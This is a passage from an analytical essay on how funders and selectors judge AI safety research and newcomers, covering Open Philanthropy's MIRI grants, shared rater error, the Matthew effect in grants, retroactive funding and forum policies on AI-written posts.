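Soares objected that the review separated results that belonged together. He agreed that the paper on delayed answers and another on assigning consistent probabilities to related claims were not very interesting by themselves. MIRI valued them because the obvious methods for achieving the papers' two goals turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine them led to a more general result called logical induction. A reviewer who read only one of the papers could judge it accurately and still miss why MIRI valued it.

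MIRI had also predicted that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If that was right, their reaction was about equally likely either way, so it is little evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. But an organisation doing poor work could make the same prediction and be right. Open Philanthropy acknowledged the problem and saw no compelling alternative, apart from the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers.

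### From $500,000 to $3.75 million

Despite its doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016. It had considered $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. The review helped to rule out that larger grant, but Open Philanthropy thought that people could make a case for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

One argument for giving MIRI some money was that the review might be wrong. MIRI had worked on the risks of advanced AI for years when few others did, and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to assess its research. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about the subject longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy also wanted more people and more varied approaches in the field, and gave MIRI credit for drawing attention to the alignment problem early.

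A year later, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI much more. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, for two main reasons. The first was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who cared about AI safety and had an outstanding reputation. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. The second reason, unrelated to the quality of the research, was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

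Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research after weighing most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but it had become more confident that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". That chance is reasonable to care about in a heavy-tailed field, and averaging the reviewers' scores would have hidden the one opinion that mattered most.

A single enthusiastic review is weaker evidence of quality when the funder has asked more people. If one in ten qualified researchers would love a particular piece of mediocre work, a funder who consults ten of them has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one who does. But the reviewer in 2017 was judging a newer and more complete result, so the enthusiasm may have reflected real progress. Open Philanthropy said it wouldn't normally make such a large grant on this basis alone.

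### Experts can agree and be wrong

Averaging experts' ratings reduces their separate mistakes but not the ones they share. Suppose that each rating is the sum of three parts:

rating = value + error shared by all the raters + the rater's own error

Write V, S and E for the variances of the three parts, and assume that the parts are independent of one another. The average of n raters then has a correlation with the true value of

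√(V / (V + S + E/n))

The table compares two invented groups of experts in which any two experts' ratings correlate at 0.5. In the first group, the experts agree only because they can all partly see the value of the work (V = 2, S = 0, E = 2). In the second, half of their agreement comes from an error they share (V = 1, S = 1, E = 2).

| Raters averaged | Correlation with true value, no shared error | Correlation with true value, shared error |
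|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

In the second group, adding raters can never raise the correlation above 0.71. Six raters reduce error only as much as 2.25 raters with independent errors would. The experts agree equally well in both groups, so nobody could tell the groups apart from their ratings.

Experts on AI safety have many opportunities to pick up the same errors. Sempere recruited friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted. Funders often do the same, and tend to trust people who think as they do. The field also reuses judges. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant*, Amodei, one of the advisers on MIRI, helped assess applications to another organisation's AI safety grant round. Experts can also pick up the same errors by reading the same arguments. One adviser's sceptical review of MIRI's paper on checking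 proofs cites an essay by Christiano in support, so two advisers' doubts about that paper might come from a single argument.

Bringing in outsiders helps if they make different mistakes from insiders. The academics who reviewed MIRI's work had less stake in debates about AI risk, but they shared professional tastes. Several criticised algorithms that would take far too long to run. Soares thought this missed the point, because MIRI was trying to find out what good reasoning looks like in principle before making it practical. He said that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't suit the standard methods of computer science. But the academics and the advisers were mostly unimpressed for different reasons. The academics found the results easy or impractical, while the advisers doubted that they mattered for safety. Because their objections differed, the two groups are less likely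 to have been making the same mistake.

Zhang raised a different problem after taking part in Sempere's first experiment. He argued that most research has its impact through a few very specific events. A report might lead one funder to make a better or worse decision, or a blog post might persuade a few particular people to join the field. He had little idea which of these events had happened for most of the documents, so he had little intuition about how much good they had done. (He added that this might just be an excuse for his own ratings.)

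Suppose a paper is worth 1,000 units if a certain AI company used it and 1 unit if it didn't, and outsiders put the chance that the company used it at 2 per cent. Their best estimate of its value is 0.02 × 1,000 + 0.98 × 1, or about 21 units. Every outsider could reach this estimate by sound reasoning, but the true value would be either 48 times higher or 21 times lower. One engineer at the company could give a better answer than all of them. When funders rate finished research, finding out who used it may therefore be more useful than asking for more opinions.

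### Does discussion help?

After the first experiment, Leech suggested that raters discuss their largest disagreements and then rate again. He thought large differences often came from a fact that only one rater knew, such as how few buyers of a famous book had read it. Sempere proposed a similar process based on the Delphi method, in which experts estimate separately, see one another's reasons and then revise their estimates.

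Sempere's second experiment tried this, but it had no comparison group that re-estimated the grants without talking. He suggested checking the result by having a separate group, or one person with good judgement, value the same grants independently. In the NeurIPS experiments, reviewers discussed the papers within their committees, and each committee still rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Discussion may make the members of a group agree more with each other without bringing their decisions closer to another group's.

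Discussion can also change which projects win. A commenter on Sempere's first experiment cited research suggesting that evaluators who share information pay more attention to each other's criticism than to praise, which makes funding more conservative. In a heavy-tailed field that could lose a lot of value, because the exceptional project may be one that most evaluators dislike. Leech himself expected discussion to work less well when some people are more persuasive or have higher status than others. He suggested keeping the first ratings and awarding part of the money according to them. Open Philanthropy had its reviewers write down their opinions before its staff and advisers met, so it at least had a record of what the reviewers thought beforehand.

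### Do written questions help?

Another proposal is to give every rater the same list of questions or criteria. Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers about a paper's novelty, technical quality, significance and clarity, and about how hard the results would be for someone else to derive. Its form gave sample answers to the last question, from a month's work for a graduate student to six months' work for a few people in the field. The reviewers of the paper on delayed answers still gave estimates ranging from a day or two to a couple of weeks.

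The form did make it easy to see what the reviewers disagreed about. Overall verdicts alone wouldn't have shown that one reviewer could list nine earlier works on the same problem and the other couldn't think of any. But we can't tell from this whether rubrics improve agreement, because nobody reviewed the same papers without the form. A rubric could even increase shared error. If it leaves out an important question, such as whether a result will hold for future AI systems, all the reviewers may neglect it.

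For important decisions, Sempere recommends breaking a judgement into steps and estimating each one. He tried this for the Centre for the Governance of AI, the group behind the Oxford research. He guessed a 12 per cent chance of human-level AI before 2030, a 30 per cent chance that it would be built in Britain if it arrived by then, and a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would build it if it was built in Britain. He also guessed that the centre's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 55 per cent. From these figures he calculated that it had reduced existential risk by about 0.081 percentage points.

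The figures multiply to 0.162 points, twice as much. He seems to have multiplied by the initial 50 per cent as well. When he replaced the single guesses with ranges and changed his mind about one of them, he got 0.52 points. The estimate is very rough, but a reader can quickly find the error because all the steps are there. That isn't possible when a rater says only that one grant is worth 3.3 times as much as another.

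### Can funders score raters on their predictions?

Funders could also track which raters predict well and give them more weight. Before the reviews of MIRI's work, Open Philanthropy asked Soares to predict the results. He gave the outside review of the paper on checking proofs a 25 per cent chance of being "bad", 65 per cent of "meh" and 10 per cent of "good", and it turned out to be "good".

One way to score such a forecast is to add up the squared differences between the probabilities and what happened, counting the actual outcome as 1 and the others as 0. A lower score is better. For this paper,

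0.25² + 0.65² + (1 − 0.10)² ≈ 1.30

Giving each outcome a one-in-three chance would have scored 0.67. Soares did better on the paper about assigning consistent probabilities, where he gave a 60 per cent chance of "meh" and 20 per cent each of "good" and "bad". Both outside reviews were lukewarm. If they count as "meh", he scored 0.24 on each. Open Philanthropy asked for the predictions to help it interpret the reviews, not to decide how far to trust Soares in future, and a handful of forecasts would be too few to decide that.

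These scores also measure how well Soares predicted other people's opinions. If reviewers share an error, somebody who understands the error will predict their opinions accurately. Sempere originally planned to have forecasters predict how highly a trusted group would rate new projects, which would have had the same weakness. The plan would also have rewarded forecasters for predicting ratings that changed depending on how the app asked the question.

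Funders could instead ask raters to predict events. For the newcomer's lie-detecting probe, they might ask each rater for the probability that an independent team will reproduce the result within a year, and the probability that an AI company will be using the probe within two. These predictions can be checked later, and Zhang thinks most impact depends on specific events of this kind. Sempere's experiments and the review of MIRI did not test whether people who predict such events well are also better judges of value. They might not be, since a rater could correctly predict which techniques companies will adopt and still be wrong about which of them make a catastrophe less likely.

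## Is later funding evidence that earlier work was good?

When a funder renews a grant, or someone who has finished a training programme raises money for a new project, people tend to conclude that the earlier work was good. The new grant looks like a good rating from an expert who backed it with money.

Later funding is evidence that earlier work was good only if the later funder knew the work, judged it independently, and gave the money because of its quality. Suppose a newcomer who built a lie-detecting probe with one grant gets $80,000 from a second funder. The second grant is good evidence that the probe works if the funder had an engineer test it first. It adds no evidence if the funder saw the first grant on the newcomer's CV and assumed that somebody had already checked the probe.

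### Applicants on either side of a cutoff

Sociologists call the tendency of success to bring more success the *Matthew effect*. It is hard to measure because people who win early grants may win later ones simply by being better researchers. A *regression discontinuity design* gets around this by comparing people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost.

Say that a committee ranks 100 applicants and has money for 20. The applicants in 20th and 21st place are probably about equally good, since a different set of reviewers could easily have put them the other way round, but only one of them gets a grant. Over many such rounds, a researcher can calculate

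effect of the grant = average later outcome just above the cutoff − average later outcome just below it

Applicants' ability presumably rises gradually from the bottom of the ranking to the top, so if later success jumps exactly at the funding cutoff, the grant is the likely cause.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) applied this method to a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent PhD graduates. It compared the two lowest-ranked winners in each competition with the two highest-ranked losers.

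| | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Later applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Later won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Became a full professor | 19% | 28% |

After four years, the narrow winners had raised an average of €40,000 more from four later grant competitions than the narrow losers had. After eight years the gap was about €180,000, and the winners had raised more than twice as much as the losers, not counting the original grant. Elsewhere in the ranking, applicants with neighbouring ranks did about equally well afterwards, whether both had won or both had lost.

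Narrow losers were no more likely than narrow winners to have left academia or the country, but they applied for fewer grants and often stopped applying. When they did apply, they won about 25 per cent of the time (10/40), compared with 44 per cent for the narrow winners (26/59). If the losers had applied as often as the winners with the same 25 per cent success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have got a mid-career grant. By this estimate, applying less often accounts for about 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups, and a lower success rate accounts for the other 11.

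The winners' higher success rate doesn't seem to come from better research. Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or h-index (a measure that combines the two), before or after the competition. They suggest that later reviewers were impressed by the first grant itself, but they can't rule out that the money gave winners time to write better proposals.

The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Other researchers repeated the comparison using 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Overall, 26 per cent of applicants who received early funding later won more funding from the same funder, compared with 15 per cent of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20 and 18 per cent, so most of the overall gap came from differences between the applicants. The remaining effect arose mainly because funded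 applicants applied again more often. Reviewers didn't clearly favour them. However, most of these programmes had no exact cutoff, and the data excluded money from other funders.

### What the gap does to the measure

Dutch researchers who narrowly won an early grant were about as good to begin with as those who narrowly lost. Yet if the two groups were the same size, the early winners received 72 per cent of the mid-career grants that went to either group. An official checking whether the early grants went to the right people would probably take this as a sign of the committee's good judgement, even though the committee's decision produced most of the difference.

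Later funding is still some evidence that earlier work was good. The gap between the best and worst applicants in the Dutch study was about €450,000, and the jump at the cutoff accounts for 40 per cent of it. Some of the rest probably reflects real differences in ability, and some may reflect tastes that early and late reviewers share. Bol asks in *Inequality in science funding* (University of Amsterdam, 2018) whether funders should count earlier funding as a sign of merit at all.

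Some people have proposed making the same comparison for applicants to AI safety training programmes. Until somebody does, the staff of a programme whose alumni raise a lot of money can't tell how much of it is due to the programme's name.

### A small number of funders

Dutch academics could apply to a national funder or a European one, with different reviewers. AI safety researchers often have less choice. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guesses that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has little confidence in it. He used to work at Coefficient Giving, by far the largest AI safety funder. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, have all been in the field for a long time.

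These funders also advise one another. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a Coefficient Giving staff member mentions dozens of other funders that the organization advises. Coefficient Giving also says that the grants it can recommend to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants it makes with its main partner's money. Grants from two funders to the same researcher may therefore reflect only one funder's judgment.

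FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, raised over $30 million in 2025. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. An outsider can't tell from the list whether they examined its research separately or some of them relied on the others.

Funders who never speak to each other can still repeat one opinion if they ask the same people. *What's wrong with grantmaking* quotes questions for assessing an applicant, including what their references look like and how strongly past colleagues endorse them. A newcomer may have only one mentor who can write a detailed reference, and every funder will read it.

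A simple model shows how much copying weakens the evidence. Suppose that a funder who judges independently supports 60 per cent of good applicants and 20 per cent of weak ones. A grant from this funder triples the odds that an applicant is good. Now suppose that half the time a second funder simply follows the first, and otherwise judges independently. Among applicants who already have the first grant, the second funder supports

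good applicants: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%
weak applicants: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60%

The second funder accepts 80 per cent of the good applicants and 60 per cent of the weak ones, so the second grant multiplies the odds by only 80/60, or about 1.3. A refusal halves the odds, because the second funder turns down 20 per cent of the good applicants and 40 per cent of the weak ones. A refusal from a fully independent funder would have the same effect, because a funder who copies the first grant never refuses.

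Funders also reject applications for reasons unrelated to the applicant. Hazell regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay plausibly deserving proposals because it had too few staff to investigate them. His former colleague said that several well-regarded organisations still needed money partly because some want to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and partly because it can't re-examine every organisation's needs every few months.

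### Renewals and moving standards

A funder deciding on a renewal usually knows the work better than a new funder would. Coefficient Giving says that it has learned from watching its grants since 2015, that it sees private information about grantees, and that it tries to expand the best performers. A large renewal from such a funder is reasonable evidence that a project went well. But the staff are partly judging their own earlier decision, so the renewal isn't an independent opinion.

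Some renewals involve hardly any new judgement. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund renewed its support for Ought, a non-profit that tried out alignment ideas in practical applications. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes the fund's reasoning as "largely the same" as in the previous round. The fund also wanted to diversify Ought's funding, nearly all of which came from two sources. That is a sensible reason for a grant, but it is unrelated to the quality of Ought's research.

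The difficulty of getting a grant also depends on how much money is available. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived during that round, so the fund reopened applications for two weeks. It gave $875,150 to 21 grantees. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by a former chair, reports that the fund supported 34 of 211 applications (16 per cent) in 2020 and 263 of 878 (30 per cent) in the year to March 2023. The applications may have improved, but a grant from the second period still distinguishes its recipient less from other applicants than one from the first.

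The fund's managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and approved those with a high enough average. The threshold was between 2.0 and 2.5 for years and later rose to 2.9. A project that scored 2.7 would have got its first grant under the old threshold and been refused a renewal under the new one, even if the managers' opinion of it never changed.

### Do the funders know which grants worked?

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe argued that the major AI safety funders have almost no way of learning whether they choose grants well. He had led the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that sought money from these funders and stopped operating when it could no longer pay its staff. He therefore had a grievance, and he wrote mainly about governance grants rather than technical research.

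Green-Lowe first complained that the five largest institutional funders, among them Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, applied no formal scoring criteria to most governance applications. Open Philanthropy published a list of considerations, such as track record and strategic judgement, but weighed them "holistically". Green-Lowe had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services, where a housing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised. He thought that without written criteria, grantmakers would drift towards projects they happened to like.

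He also argued that the funders couldn't learn from experience to correct their mistakes. A funder fighting malaria can see whether fewer people fall ill where it spends money, and so work out which of its methods pick good projects. A funder trying to prevent a single catastrophe gets no such feedback. A governance paper may impress other researchers and be cited often even if no one can explain who was supposed to act differently after reading it.

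Green-Lowe sent the five funders his essay a week before publishing it, and reported several of their views. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund had formal criteria, and said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles. Another had once liked the idea of estimating how much each project would reduce the chance of doom, measured in millionths, but had come to think such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best guesses. A grantmaker warned that if funders counted advocates' meetings with congressional staff, advocates would arrange hundreds of useless ones.

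Green-Lowe replied that a funder could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule the total whenever it seemed wrong. His comparison with housing is limited, because inspectors can count apartments and look at the beds. For research he suggested measures such as papers per dollar, which researchers could easily raise without doing better work, as Goodhart's law predicts. His case for asking funders to write down their reasons is stronger. One evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund told Green-Lowe's group that he had mainly deferred to people in Washington. Anyone who knows that can give his verdict less weight, whereas a bare list of grants would make it look like an independent opinion.

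Coefficient Giving's staff would say they do get feedback, because they have watched their grants for a decade. Hazell points to MATS, which received $250,000 in 2019 when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now takes around 100 at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that the founders could build an organisation, but weaker evidence about the research, because MATS could only grow that much if funders kept paying for it, and the same funders pay for many of the jobs its alumni take. Hazell says that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, so outsiders can't check them.

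### Looking up what the grantees did

A more direct approach is to ignore later funding and check what grantees did with the money. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) did this for two of the fund's rounds, at least two years after the grants. He searched Google and two forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what he thought the grant was expected to achieve.

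| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48 per cent, did at least as well as expected. Sempere gives a success rate of 30 to 40 per cent, which matches his figures if the five excluded grants count towards the total. The biggest uncertainty is the six grants he could find little about, which received more money than any other group. If all six succeeded, the rate among the 23 would be 74 per cent. He first took a lack of information as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of the grants, he learned that people had produced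 work that was unpublished or hard to find.

Sempere's categories also depend on expectations, so a modest project that went to plan counts as a success even if an ambitious one that fell short did more good. Some of the grants also funded work other than research. Robert Miles, for example, received $39,000 to make videos about AI alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this more successful than expected, but noted that the grant's value depended on whether the videos led anyone to become a researcher or a donor, which he couldn't measure.

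The retrospective is one person's quick assessment, and Sempere kept most of it private to avoid hurting people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed. Commenters thought that the fund had changed a lot by 2021. Sempere noticed that grantees with experience of the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better, which is discouraging for newcomers. He was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had done a similar assessment. If the value of grants is heavy-tailed, a hit rate of about half doesn't show that the fund chose badly.

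### Paying for research after it is finished

Funders could wait to judge a project until they can see its results, an approach called *retroactive funding*. The simplest version is a prize. In late 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize, which paid people for ideas they had already published. The first round drew more than 40 entries, and the organisers gave away $15,000 instead of the planned $5,000. The top prize went to Scott Garrabrant for a post classifying the ways Goodhart's law operates. But the organisers picked the winners within weeks of the deadline, when they knew little more about the work's effects than an ordinary funder would have.

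A prize also doesn't help a newcomer who needs to pay rent while doing the research. *Impact certificates* are meant to solve this. A certificate is a tradable claim to the credit for a project. An investor pays for the project in return for the certificate, hoping to sell it to a philanthropist if the project turns out well. The philanthropist pays nothing if the project fails. If the lie-detecting probe costs $20,000 to build, and the investor sees a 10 per cent chance of selling the certificate for $300,000, the expected return is $30,000 and the investment is worth making.

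By the time the philanthropist decides, other people may have reproduced the result, and an AI company may or may not have used the probe. These facts are very useful, but the philanthropist still has to judge how much the probe lowered the chance of a catastrophe. Investors will fund whatever they expect the philanthropist to like, so if the philanthropist overrates mathematics, they will pay for too much of it.

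Certificates can also encourage dangerous projects, because their price can't fall below zero. Suppose a project is equally likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million or to raise it by 3 in a million. On average it raises the risk by 1 in a million, but an investor can sell the certificate if things go well and loses only the original stake if they go badly. The philanthropist could refuse to buy certificates for projects that were bad bets from the start. But then somebody has to judge how good each project looked before anyone knew the result, which retroactive funding was supposed to make unnecessary.

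## How well does a newcomer's early work predict later contributions?

A programme or employer choosing between newcomers often has to guess from one project, which may have taken three months and which nobody has had time to cite or build on.

A first project also leaves some important skills untested. The mentor often chooses the question and suggests the method, because a beginner who spends two months of a three-month project looking for a question will have nothing to show at the end. The finished paper is then evidence that the newcomer can run experiments and write them up, but not that they can find a question worth answering.

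The records of established scientists give some idea of how little one paper reveals. Roberta Sinatra and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the Evolution of Individual Scientific Impact*, looked at where scientists' most cited papers came in the order in which they had published them. The most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between. If someone will publish 30 papers, the chance that the first will be the most cited is therefore about 3 per cent. The study explains this with a simple model:

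citations of a paper = Q × luck

Each scientist has a value of Q that stays about the same throughout their career, while luck varies from paper to paper. If Q really is stable, early papers contain some information about later ones. But a successful first paper may come from a high Q or from luck, and a selector needs more papers to average out some of the luck. The study covered people who published for many years, so it can't show whether a first paper predicts who will stay in a field. It also measured citations, which are a poor proxy for reducing risk.

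### How much of the work was the mentor's?

The first author of a machine-learning paper is usually the person who did most of the work. The author list doesn't show who had the idea or who noticed that the first version of the experiment was flawed. How much a paper reveals about a newcomer depends on how much the mentor helped, as the invented numbers in this table illustrate.

| Mentor | Strong newcomers who produce a good paper | Weak newcomers who produce a good paper | Effect of a good paper on the odds that the newcomer is strong | Effect of no good paper |
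|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely involved | 90% | 60% | × 1.5 | × 0.25 |
| Mostly absent | 50% | 10% | × 5 | × 0.56 |

A good paper is much stronger evidence of a newcomer's ability if the mentor was mostly absent. Failure counts heavily against a newcomer who had a lot of help, but only a little against one who was left alone. A hiring manager who doesn't know how the mentor works can't tell how much weight to give either result.

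AI agents make it even harder to tell what the newcomer did. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering for two papers, so working code is weaker evidence of a newcomer's skill than it was a few years ago.

Many safety researchers think that some of their colleagues' work is useless or even harmful. An assessor with a low opinion of the mentor's research agenda may mark the newcomer down for it, even if the newcomer joined the project because it was their only offer.

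### Researchers who looked unpromising

Lawrence Chan wrote *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) to encourage people who had taken a rejection too seriously. Chan had no background in mathematics when he first heard about AI safety in 2014, and he couldn't program when he started university. In 2015 a workshop organiser told him he probably wasn't good enough at maths to contribute. OpenAI turned him down for internships in 2017 and 2018 without an interview, and conference reviewers harshly criticised his first paper. By 2023 he was evaluating AI models at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and in one year had been involved in at least five papers he was proud of.

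Beth Barnes, who ran the evaluations project there, told Chan that she had spent most of a summer internship stuck on what she thought was a problem with an algorithm but was actually a bug she had introduced at the beginning. She concluded that she wasn't suited to technical research. Later, an AI company decided not to extend her fixed-term role and offered her a very junior job as an operations assistant instead. The evaluations project has since become METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI models.

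These stories show that selectors sometimes reject people who go on to do well, but not how often, because Chan gathered them from people who had succeeded. Someone who was rejected and never produced good research would be unlikely to appear in such a post.

Chan's main explanation is that selectors have very little information. Reviewers in the first round of admissions to Berkeley's AI PhD programme were supposed to spend only about ten minutes on each application, and even a full day of interviews gives an employer a few hours of evidence. Much of that evidence depends on luck. A coding test may include a problem the candidate solved last week, or the interview may be at 7 a.m., when Chan himself performs much worse. Both he and Barnes know of a good candidate whom an employer rejected because of a clerical error and later hired.

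He thinks a first impression at a party or conference is worth even less. A senior researcher may be busy or shy, and one who tells a newcomer they're unlikely to become a great researcher may just be repeating the base rate.

Job trials last longer, so they are more informative. But when Barnes ran trials, people's performance seemed to depend heavily on whether they worked from the office and how much attention she gave them. She mostly wanted to know how fast they would improve, which is harder to judge than how good they already are. She was also confused that several people she turned down had better technical skills than she'd had at their age.

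### One researcher's ratings of 60 people

Chan's appendix also includes rare data that a senior safety researcher sent him on condition of anonymity. The researcher listed people they had met before 2021, guessed how promising each had seemed at the time, and rated how promising each seemed now, often after Googling them. For the 60 people who were junior and already motivated by AI safety when the researcher met them, ratings rose by an average of 0.05 on a ten-point scale, and the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37.

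The researcher concluded that their first impressions were calibrated but noisy. The average change of 0.05 shows only that these impressions weren't too generous or too harsh overall. Randomly shuffling the 60 later ratings among the 60 people would not change that average.

The standard deviation is hard to interpret without knowing how much the ratings themselves varied. If the earlier and later ratings both have a standard deviation of s, the correlation between them is

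r = 1 − 1.37² / (2s²)

The post doesn't give s, but most of the ratings were between 5 and 8, so it could plausibly be about 1. The correlation would then be only 0.06, making the first impressions almost useless. If s was 1.5, the correlation would be 0.58, which is respectable for a single meeting.

Other details suggest that the first impressions had some predictive value. The people who had seemed most promising usually stayed promising or slipped slightly. If the correlation had been near zero, their later ratings would have fallen almost to the average. But the two people with the highest later ratings had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The researcher admitted to being "pretty bad at identifying great people from a single meeting when they are junior".

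The first ratings are also guesses made years later. Someone who knows how a career turned out may misremember having expected it, so the original impressions were probably less accurate than these figures suggest. The later ratings are also one person's opinion. If the researcher undervalues theoretical work, for example, both ratings of a good theorist will be too low but will still agree. Some of the changes in ratings may reflect real improvement.

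### When is a difference in ratings worth acting on?

Suppose that applicants' true ability and the errors in their ratings both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Since ability and error vary equally, half of any gap between two applicants' ratings is error on average. If the gap is d, the difference in true ability has a mean of d/2 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the higher-rated applicant is truly better is therefore Φ(d/2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable is below x.

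| Gap in ratings | Chance that the higher-rated applicant is better |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |

When two applicants' ratings differ by 0.2, choosing the higher-rated one is barely better than tossing a coin. Adding a second, independent rater doesn't help much. If the applicants' average ratings differ by 0.2, the chance of choosing the better applicant rises only to 56 per cent. If the averages differ by 2, it is 95 per cent.

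Popular programmes often have to choose between applicants with similar ratings. In this example, a programme that admits the top tenth of applicants by rating would turn away slightly more than half of those who are truly in the top tenth. The ratings are still useful, because choosing at random would turn away nine-tenths of them.

### Unfamiliar work and polished work

Selectors can reject someone whose work is good but unfamiliar, or accept someone because of fluent writing or a famous mentor. Chan says a preprint server twice rejected Neel Nanda's research on grokking, in which a neural network suddenly learns a general rule long after it has memorised its training examples. A leading conference later highlighted an updated version. Chan has also noticed people's attitude to a researcher change when they hear the researcher once worked with somebody important, and he thinks this is very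 bad.

Stricter selection usually keeps out more bad work but also more good work, because selectors can only judge so well. A moderator of the forum LessWrong describes this trade-off for posts in *LW moderation my current thoughts and questions* (2023), and adds that the right standard depends on how many new people are arriving.

Suppose 100 newcomers each submit one post, and ten of the posts are good. Moderators accept 80 per cent of the good posts and 10 per cent of the bad ones, so readers see eight good posts and nine bad ones. Then chatbots bring in another 900 bad posts. Under the same standard, readers would see eight good posts and 99 bad ones. If moderators became strict enough to accept only 1 per cent of bad posts, they might also accept only 40 per cent of good ones. Readers would then see about ten bad posts and four good ones, and four newcomers who wrote good posts would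 lose their readers because of what other people submitted.

### How forums screen new authors

The essay *LLM acceptable use policy* dates LessWrong's first policy on AI-generated text to 24 March 2025. The policy let established users write with the help of AI if they added significant value and vouched for the result, but didn't let first-time authors use any AI text. Moderators reported receiving four or five AI-written posts a day, which they considered clearly worse than the others. One moderator tried to spend only a few minutes on each new user and relied partly on style to spot AI writing, but said it was getting harder to spot.

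Clear writing used to be better evidence of a newcomer's ability. If 70 per cent of strong newcomers and 20 per cent of weak ones can write clearly, clear writing multiplies the odds that an author is strong by 3.5. If chatbots raise those shares to 95 and 90 per cent, clear writing multiplies the odds by less than 1.06.

Rejecting posts that sound like a chatbot can also exclude good researchers. One fluent speaker of English as a second language objected that they needed AI to check their grammar and technical terms, but that all the ideas were their own. The moderators refused to make exceptions for second-language speakers or people with disabilities, because they had no time to investigate each case. LessWrong's *Moderation Log* from mid-2025 includes a rejected post whose author had disclosed using ChatGPT for editing and summarising, and insisted that the arguments were their own.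 Another post, on AI and ethics, was labelled "difficult to evaluate, with potential yellow flags". That verdict is reasonable when a moderator has only a few minutes, but it could also apply to an original idea.

In 2026 LessWrong admitted that it had enforced its old policy on AI text fairly consistently for new users but very inconsistently for everyone else. It now requires authors to put AI text in labelled blocks, and automatically rejects posts that score too high on a detector, whether the user is new or established. Authors can still use AI for research if they write the text themselves. A new author whose post is mostly labelled AI text is unlikely to get it approved.

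The moderators' main reason is that readers treat a post as testimony about what its author believes. An author who never noticed making a claim can't explain why they are so confident of it. Nanda objected that he had written several popular posts by dictating a draft, having an AI tidy it and editing the result, and might have to label them all as AI writing. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and had scored zero on the detector. They said they would judge borderline cases by eye, which is easier when they already know the author.

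Other critics want moderators to reject bad work instead of AI text. They point out that someone who spends weeks getting good research out of an AI will be rejected along with someone who spent a minute. A moderator answered that models couldn't yet do alignment research by themselves at a reasonable cost. Chen and colleagues' agents have since come up with better fixes for known faults in models than human researchers did, which weakens this answer, at least for research with a numerical target.

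In its standard rejection notice, LessWrong tells new authors that it gets too many AI essays to review them all thoroughly, and advises them to write something short about their strongest argument. Authors who wrote every word themselves can message the moderators to convince them that they are real people. The site also publishes what it rejects, and its *Rejected Content Section* explains that this lets other people catch the moderators' mistakes. In *A letter to the editor*, one new member complained about how many posts the moderators had turned down because they suspected AI use.

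The EA Forum (2026) has used labels instead. It used to ask authors to disclose their use of AI, but some disclosed it unnecessarily when they had barely used it, and others claimed to have substantially edited posts they had hardly touched. Since July 2026 it has been testing automatic labels based on a detector's score.

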